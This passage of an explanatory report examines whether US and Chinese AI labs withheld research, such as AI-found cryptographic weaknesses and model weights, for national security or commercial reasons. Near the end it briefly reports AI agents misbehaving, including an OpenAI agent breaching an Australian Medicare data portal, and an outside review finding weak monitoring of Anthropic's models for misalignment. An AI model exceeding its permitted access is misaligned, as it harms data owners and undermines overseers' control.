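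The NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules. Reuters reported that the agency's proposals included security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limits on customers' ability to use commercial models to find cryptographic weaknesses, and first access for the agency to any significant code-breaking result. The last proposal resembles the review that Inman persuaded academics to try in 1981, but academics could ignore the NSA's advice. Reuters could not determine whether the new rules would be compulsory. One US official told the *Times* that the NSA did not think it had the legal authority to impose binding restrictions.

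The labs had already partly adopted one of these proposals. In the joint statement, they said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards cover both commercial and internal models. The companies did not say whether officials had asked for this. They may well have wanted it themselves, since neither would want a customer to repeat the discovery and sell it. But academics who use the same models to test encryption could lose a valuable tool.

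### How ordinary disclosure works

Security researchers usually handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells the software's owner, who writes a fix. They agree on a publication date, and the finder often sets a deadline to keep the owner from delaying. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. Governments may learn about the flaw early, but they do not usually decide when the finder can publish.

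| | Ordinary software flaw | Lattice papers | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns first | The software's owner | A panel of cryptographers and the US government | The US government, which briefed Britain's cyber agency |
| Deadline for publication | Often 90 days | None announced | None announced |
| Who decides | The finder, usually after talking to the owner | Apparently Anthropic | The labs and officials, in unknown proportions |
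| What the public gets | Technical details, usually after a repair | Full papers and proofs | A general warning and advice to switch |

A 90-day disclosure deadline is poorly suited to a mathematical weakness. Nobody owns elliptic curves, so no single company can issue a fix. Thousands of companies have to replace the algorithm in their own products, and a browser can't stop using it until websites have switched too. Most of them would finish years after the deadline. Replacing the algorithm also wouldn't protect messages that a spy had already recorded.

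A software owner wants to fix its product, but the NSA could also use an elliptic curve attack against anyone who has not yet switched. There is no evidence that it has done so, and the agency publicly urged people to stop using vulnerable encryption, which would make the attack less useful for spying. Still, as with IBM's secret about DES, the public has to trust the agency's judgment without seeing the findings.

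### For and against withholding

The best argument for secrecy is that defenders can act without knowing how the attack works. They need to switch to post-quantum encryption, as the NSA has told them. Publishing the method would mostly help attackers, who could use it immediately while companies spent years replacing their systems. US officials particularly worried that, with enough computing power, China could find the same weakness and read encrypted data it had stolen over the past 15 years or so. They also feared that China might steal the labs' work. The labs at least partly shared this concern, since they restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

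The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued in *Fortune* on 4 December that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement and noted that American labs are not the only ones doing research. They did not mention the reported pause, but readers could easily take the statement as a polite objection to it.

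The dates give her argument some support. OpenAI apparently reproduced Anthropic's result within about a month. If two American companies can reach it that quickly, a capable foreign lab may not be far behind. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. OpenAI's speed would be weaker evidence if it already knew that Anthropic had succeeded, because it is much easier to look for an attack that you know exists. The companies wrote that they had found the weaknesses "separately", but one may still have heard about the other's success.

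After 2 December, though, foreign researchers could tell that current AI models could find a serious weakness, much as Flerov had drawn his conclusion from the missing physics papers. This makes a halt in American research harder to justify, because it slows the people looking for further weaknesses while their competitors have a new reason to hurry. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the work anyway.

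Goldwasser's argument applies to stopping research, which is a separate decision from publishing the results. A lab can keep looking for weaknesses and warn defenders while temporarily keeping the method secret. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly took roughly this position. Even a year's delay would help if the biggest banks and websites switched in that time, because fewer people would be exposed when somebody else found the attack.

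Independent experts also need more information, because they can't judge the strength of other curves without knowing what went wrong with this one. The labs could have named the affected curves and kept the method secret. This would have helped attackers narrow their search, but it would also have told companies which systems to replace first. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The labs employ many such people, and would have to seek exemptions for them or give the work to Americans.

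## Chinese AI labs under state attention, 2025 and 2026

American officials wanted to keep the encryption findings from China. The Chinese government has also become protective of what its AI labs know. It has reportedly restricted foreign travel by leading researchers, and in April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of an AI startup founded in China. Yet Chinese labs still publish the weights of most of their best models, while the leading American labs keep theirs private. Close attention from security officials therefore doesn't always lead a lab to publish less.

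### How the state steers private labs

The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Officials can influence a private lab through data rules, security reviews, Communist Party channels, purchasing and access to computing power, so they have little need to take it over. They also have good reason not to, because a lab run by bureaucrats could lose the talented young engineers and quick experiments it depends on.

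Under rules that took effect in 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with China's internet regulator before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Carnegie Endowment (2023) research on the origins of China's AI rules identifies control of information as a central goal. American testers, by contrast, have concentrated on hacking and weapons. In 2026, new ethics rules extended official review into development, according to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026). Authorities must now organize an expert review when a company develops a highly autonomous decision-making system or a model that could mobilize the public, unless another regulator has already approved the work.

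The filing rule applies to services inside China, so it gives officials little control over weights that a lab posts for developers elsewhere.

The state can also offer labs money and computing power. State-owned companies are building large computing centers, and the current five-year plan calls for the government to buy computing services. American chip controls have left Chinese labs short of computing power, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with whoever allocates it. Private investors still matter. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

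### DeepSeek after January 2025

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund in the eastern province of Zhejiang. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through problems step by step and nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang that month and another with President Xi Jinping in February.

In March The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek employees working on AI models had to hand over their passports. It is still unclear who ordered this. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* first attributes the confiscation to the Chinese government, then to High-Flyer. The Decoder said either could have given the order, and that Zhejiang officials were screening potential investors before letting them meet DeepSeek's managers.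 NDTV cites a journalist whose three sources, also unnamed, said the aim was to stop leaks of confidential data.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, again from unnamed sources, that the restrictions had spread. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says the report described top researchers at several private companies surrendering their passports to their employers. According to Information Age, founders, researchers and executives doing advanced work, including some at DeepSeek and Alibaba, needed official approval to go abroad, but Bloomberg's sources did not say how many people this affected. Two news organizations reported much the same thing more than a year apart, so some restriction probably exists. Whether High-Flyer acted under orders in 2025 matters more for judging the state's role. If it didn't, it may have been complying before anyone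 asked, or protecting its own secrets.

DeepSeek did not visibly publish less. In September 2025, six months after the first passport reports, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek later posted the full weights of its V4-Pro model under a license that lets people use, change and sell it, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026).

Changes in how the staff speak are harder to judge. Liang had given very few interviews before R1, so his silence afterward is weak evidence of official pressure. In November 2025 a senior researcher, Chen Deli, spoke pessimistically at a government-organized internet conference about what AI might do to jobs. His remarks did not sound like official messaging, but one appearance can't establish how free other employees feel to speak.

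Holding the passports of DeepSeek's researchers can protect knowledge that the company's published model weights don't contain. An experienced engineer knows which experiments failed and how to build the next model, so a foreign lab that hired a few of these researchers would learn things it could not get from the weights.

### Manus and the attempt to leave

The evidence about Manus is firmer because Chinese officials announced their decision. According to 荣's timeline, Manus became famous in spring 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and within two weeks several Chinese ministries had begun an investigation. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the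 purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the deal and was independent again.

The US government also blocks foreign takeovers of sensitive companies, but this case stands out because Manus had already left China. A research institute at Fudan University criticized such relocations as a way to shed a company's Chinese origins before selling it to a large American company. China's new rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July, and GMT Eight's *China’s New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line on AI* (2026) concluded that technology developed in China might remain under Beijing's control even after its owners relocate. Founders who hope to sell to a foreign buyer now have to consider this before choosing where to build.

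### The draft export controls of 16 October 2026

In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to OODA Loop's summary, the *Financial Times* cited two unnamed people as saying that the commerce ministry had discussed limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* cautioned that only meetings had been reported and no rule had been published.

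The published proposal was milder. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a license. Companies can export anything else once they register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) lists large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and sets a 15 November deadline for comments.

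The ministries would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and require a license for technology that helps find software flaws. They would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. According to 荣, a large model's core technology would need a license if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are large enough to need one. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but would need one because it ranks in the top ten.

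A company's obligations would depend on how foreigners get access to its model. The table is based on the commerce ministry's answers to reporters on the day of the announcement.

| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or other software | Not a technology export |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud servers abroad | License, which can be automatic |
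| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | License |
| Publishes its technology as open source | License, normally automatic |
| Has already published the technology | Exempt |

The ministry promised that companies could essentially proceed with open-source exports as soon as they reported them. Reporting is a light burden, but it would notify officials each time a lab published a new leading model and give them a procedure they could slow down later. If a lab's model was as good as Mythos at attacking software, officials might decide that the model fell under the ban on malicious code technology and refuse a license.

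Companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting a listed technology, even if the export is already under way. This duty began immediately and lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. Companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them. It covers sales of ownership, licenses for use abroad and any change that puts a foreigner in control of the technology's owner, as Meta's purchase of Manus would have done. Companies must state on the form who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what price. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), pointed out that the duty extends well beyond ordinary technology transfers to investments and corporate deals.

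On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately commented. The 16 October announcement only requires companies to register, so the word "obtained" suggests that officials may be treating registration as permission. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) noted that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models. Those users noticed little difference. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download within days of the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

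### Why the labs kept publishing

The labs have strong commercial reasons to give their weights away. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, explains that Chinese developers hope to gain market share with open models and then sell cloud and support services to the companies that build on them. Four of the five best open models were Chinese in August 2026. Releasing weights also helps a lab that has too few chips. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once Moonshot released the weights, other companies could run the model on their own machines.

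Moonshot has already started to limit this generosity. According to Interconnected, companies can use Kimi K3 internally for free but must make a deal with Moonshot to sell it as a service. Baidu has not released the weights of ERNIE 5.0. Commercial need can therefore lead a lab to close a model as well as open one, even when no official has asked it to.

It also can't explain why the government allowed the releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could certainly have stopped them and must have judged the risk acceptable. Part of the reason is policy, since open models put Chinese technology into businesses worldwide and undercut expensive American competitors. In July Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a final decision in favor of openness. Webster disagrees, because Xi also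 asked for security and control in the same speech, and the phrase about openness dates from a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed.

Webster also doubts that fear of dissidents will end the policy, even though control of information is central to Chinese AI rules. The most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, developers train some political discipline into the weights, and anyone using a model to reach many Chinese citizens would have to go through platforms that check users' identities.

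The other explanation is that officials allowed the releases because Chinese models were not yet dangerous enough to block. Webster cites a July 2026 assessment by American and British government testers, who rated recent Chinese models well behind American ones at offensive hacking. If this explanation is right, officials should become stricter as the gap closes. Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reports that analysts were already predicting this. The timing also fits, since officials began their private talks within about two months of the Mythos announcement. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Mythos had worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

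Commercial need best explains why the labs want to publish, and officials probably let them in large part because their models trail the frontier. The policy of spreading Chinese technology also gives officials a reason to tolerate some risk, but nobody outside the government knows how much. At a conference in Shanghai in July, lab leaders said they were under no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. That may be true, but executives were unlikely to complain about their government to foreign visitors. The government's response to the first Chinese model that rivals Mythos at hacking will be a much better test of whether officials will let labs keep publishing.

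### Differences from the United States

The Chinese government was more open than the American one in that it published a draft with numerical thresholds and asked for comments. The White House has not published its review framework, and the NSA's threshold is classified. The US Commerce Department counted foreigners' remote use of Fable 5 as an export, but Chinese officials explicitly excluded such use, so Chinese labs can keep selling to foreigners.

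American disputes were easier to follow once they began, because Anthropic sued the Pentagon and the court published the emails. Most of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's passports or the July talks comes from anonymous sources, and the labs involved have brought no public challenge. China's commerce ministry did publicly defend a lab in July, when it rejected American accusations that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by training it on the output of American models. CSET translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

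Military work is another difference, at least on the public record. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved with the military, whereas Anthropic had engineers working inside the NSA. The lack of evidence is less reassuring because reporters in China cannot sue to obtain any such contracts.

Some of this pattern appears in both the United States and China. Officials in both countries became more worried when models got good at hacking, consulted the biggest companies privately before publishing anything, and used a procedure that was not formally a license but seemed to work like one. Both governments also worried about what foreigners could learn from the labs. The US government temporarily barred foreign staff from using two models, while the Chinese government reportedly kept its own researchers in the country.

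Most of the models withheld from the public so far have been American. The Cairo Review predicted that interventions like the one against Fable 5 would make open Chinese models more attractive abroad, because officials in Washington cannot switch them off. But *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, interpreted the October draft as a sign that Beijing can stop the supply of these models if it wants to. A foreign company can keep the weights it has already downloaded, but it may need Beijing's permission to get the next version.

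## Commercial secrecy as the other explanation

American labs became less open well before officials began reviewing their models, and they mostly gave commercial reasons. A lab that publishes how it trained a model helps its competitors, so labs would have withheld some information in 2026 even if no government had cared about AI.

### The decline before 2026

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size and listed its main sources of training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted both, along with the hardware, the amount of computing power and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reasons.

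Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'* that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, considered competition the main reason for withholding details of GPT-4. Sutskever expected safety to become a reason for secrecy later, when models could do more harm. There is no public evidence that an official asked OpenAI to leave anything out of its report on the model. OpenAI discussed the model's dangers, including cyberattacks and weapons proliferation, in a long system card attached to the report.

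Google DeepMind was slower to restrict publication. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former scientists at the lab, that it had made research harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The aim was to keep competitors from benefiting. Researchers also found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

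Commercial competition explains a fixed six-month delay better than national security does. Competitors may well have found the same technique within six months, but a method that is dangerous in the hands of a foreign army would probably still be dangerous after that time. A security motive is conceivable, though, because Google was trying to win favor with the federal government that spring.

DeepMind may have lost some researchers because of its secrecy. According to Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI hiring, DeepMind made 49% of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made the lab less attractive, while current and former staff pointed to factors including rivals' cash offers and low morale.

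### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best attempt to measure the labs' openness comes from researchers at Stanford and other universities. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company has made public and give a point for every sufficient answer. In the most recent edition, 34 questions cover how the company built its flagship model, including the data, computing power and cost; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

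| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Changes in method partly explain both the sharp rise in the average score in 2024 and the sharp fall in 2025. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write their own reports, and each company revealed new information on about 16 questions on average, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine questions unchanged and made several others stricter. It also added four companies that hadn't been scored before, all of which scored below the average.

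The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers used public sources to prepare reports for six of the companies that did not write one in 2025, and these companies scored about half as much on average as those that did. A low score can therefore mean that a company did not bother to collect its answers in one place.

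Seven of the nine companies scored for transparency in both 2024 and 2025 lost points, including OpenAI, which fell from 49 to 35, and Meta, which fell from 60 to 31. Specific omissions are better evidence of a real decline than these scores. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4.

The companies' explanations were largely commercial. On 27 questions, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google said that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets and that bad actors might use them to reverse-engineer its approach. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data, and that publishing a model's risks could help people sue them. Companies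 are less likely to volunteer these two motives. None of the explanations the researchers list is a government request, although a company under a secret order could hardly have mentioned it.

The subjects the companies avoided also suggest a commercial motive. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed enough about how they protect model weights from theft to earn the point, although security officials would presumably worry about publicizing those measures. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed what their models cost to build.

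Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences in transparency scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, and less to industry-wide incentives. IBM's score of 95 supports this, because a company can evidently answer nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM estimated that its model had cost only $10 million, so it had less to lose by disclosing than a frontier lab. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, which suggests that competition at the frontier limits what any of them will publish.

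A company can also release its model weights for anyone to download and still score low on the index, as DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) did. The latest edition covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so it can't show whether the American review process of 2026 made the labs less open.

### Models that only the lab can use

A lab's best model is usually one the public has not seen. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the models inside the top companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Outsiders can't check this estimate, since only the labs know what their newest models can do. An individual model can stay unreleased for much longer than two months. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer and easier to use after its initial training, and it released its o3 model four months after announcing it.

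Much of the delay is ordinary engineering. Staff have to train the model to refuse harmful requests, make it cheaper to run and improve it on the tasks customers care about.

Labs also benefit from keeping a model to themselves. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that once a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, selling access to it gives competitors the same help. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its private data, that only its employees could use. The motive has since grown stronger. Anthropic reported that its staff produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as the average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. A lab whose model speeds up its research that much might reasonably delay selling it, even if it had no safety concerns.

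Officials can lengthen the wait before a launch, as they did with GPT-5.6. But they added only 13 days, and labs have often waited months on their own.

### How little the government sees

The America First Policy Institute thinks the government also knows too little about these models. Its main complaint is that the 30-day review under the June executive order covers only models that a lab plans to release. Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, has never released a model, so a review tied to releases would not cover its work.

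The dangers that worry the institute begin as soon as training ends. A foreign spy who stole an undisclosed model would have better hacking tools than the American agencies and companies trying to defend themselves. An employee could also misuse it, since staff often have access without the usual safeguards. The order lets developers and officials discuss whether a model "under development" is likely to be covered, but the institute finds it unclear whether officials can then test the model.

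One of its proposals would settle this by interpreting the existing voluntary framework to include any model that outperforms the lab's other models on the government's classified tests. Another would have labs report regularly, perhaps monthly, to agencies including the NSA and CAISI. The reports could cover test scores, known vulnerabilities and how much computing power each lab devotes to its undisclosed models.

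Officials have learned about some unreleased models early. Anthropic briefed them on Mythos before outsiders could use it, and the labs told the NSA about their models' progress on codebreaking months before the public heard. But the labs largely chose what to tell them, so officials who rely on these briefings can't be sure they have heard about every important model. The institute's complaint is therefore reasonable, even if it somewhat understates what the government knows.

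More reporting to agencies would not necessarily inform the public. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, observes that companies may hide new capabilities for competitive reasons, while the government may want "strategic ambiguity" about the same capabilities to gain time to respond. A lab and an agency would then both have reason to stay silent, and it would be hard to tell which was responsible. CSET accepts some confidential reporting but wants labs to publish how they assess and manage risks, with enough evidence for outside experts to reach their own conclusions.

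### More reports of incidents and risks

As the labs disclosed less about how they built their models, they began to publish more about what went wrong with them. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Such reports can embarrass a company, but competitors can learn little from them about how to build a better model. The reports also appeared during a period of intense government attention, so that attention did not stop all disclosure.

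Information Age reported that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and that the Australian government was not told until September. A company could delay such news to protect its reputation, without any encouragement from security officials.

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

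METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have withheld them for security, since describing a gap in monitoring might help somebody exploit it, or to avoid embarrassment or protect confidential work. There is no public evidence that the government asked Anthropic to withhold them. Readers still learned that the examples mattered, because Anthropic had shown them to an outside group that was free to say so.

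### Laws that require disclosure

Some governments now require labs to publish certain information. California's SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill that OpenAI had cited to the White House, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report whenever they release a new model. Developers must also tell the state's emergency services office about serious safety incidents.

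The law also covers unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. The summaries partly fill the gap that worries the America First Policy Institute, but they go to a state agency that has no codebreakers, and California exempts them from its public records law.

A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the nature of each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Researchers could use these justifications to compare how often labs cite national security and trade secrets. But they would be counting only the reasons companies chose to give, and a company might cite national security because it sounds more dignified than trade secrets.

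The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, the subject on which companies have been most secretive. Penalties for breaking the relevant rules began in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expected the requirement to raise scores in later editions of their index. If it does, a government will have increased public disclosure that commercial pressure had reduced.

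### Four tests for the government's role

Four tests can help distinguish a change that officials caused from one that a lab would have made anyway.

If national security pressure changed a lab's behavior, the change should come soon after a request, a threat or a new rule. Labs that officials approached should also behave differently from similar labs they left alone, because a change across the whole industry more likely has a common commercial cause. The lab should withhold mainly what would help an attacker or a foreign government, and keep publishing the rest. When the pressure ends, the lab should go back to what it was doing before.

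OpenAI's GPT-4 report and its limited preview of GPT-5.6 give very different results.

| Test | GPT-4 report, March 2023 | GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | No known request came first | OpenAI gave up a planned launch after officials asked |
| Comparison | Other labs withheld similar details, with no known request | OpenAI had updated a cybersecurity model days earlier with little resistance |
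| Subject | Mostly details useful to competitors | The whole model, including its harmless uses |
| Reversal | None: OpenAI's o3 earned no points for basic model information in 2025 | General release the day after officials reportedly approved it |

The GPT-4 report fails all four tests, so competition is a much better explanation than national security. The preview clearly passes the timing and reversal tests. The comparison is weaker because officials are known to have approached very few labs. According to one official, Anthropic declined a similar request to delay Fable 5, so a request alone may not always have been enough to delay a release.

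The preview does badly on the subject test, since OpenAI kept most customers from using the model even for harmless tasks like writing an email. But this test works better for papers than for releases, because an editor can cut a dangerous paragraph, while a lab can't reliably remove a model's hacking ability without harming its programming ability.

By these tests, governments caused very little of the labs' silence about how they build their models, which had set in by 2023. Governments played a much larger part in the delayed and restricted releases of June 2026 and in the later secrecy about encryption.

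The tests can still miss government influence. A lab that acts before an expected request will fail the timing test, and one that gets used to consulting officials may keep doing so after the pressure ends. Secret orders are even harder to detect. In 2010, these tests would have shown no sign that the government was keeping Yahoo quiet, because neither the company nor the officials could talk about the case.
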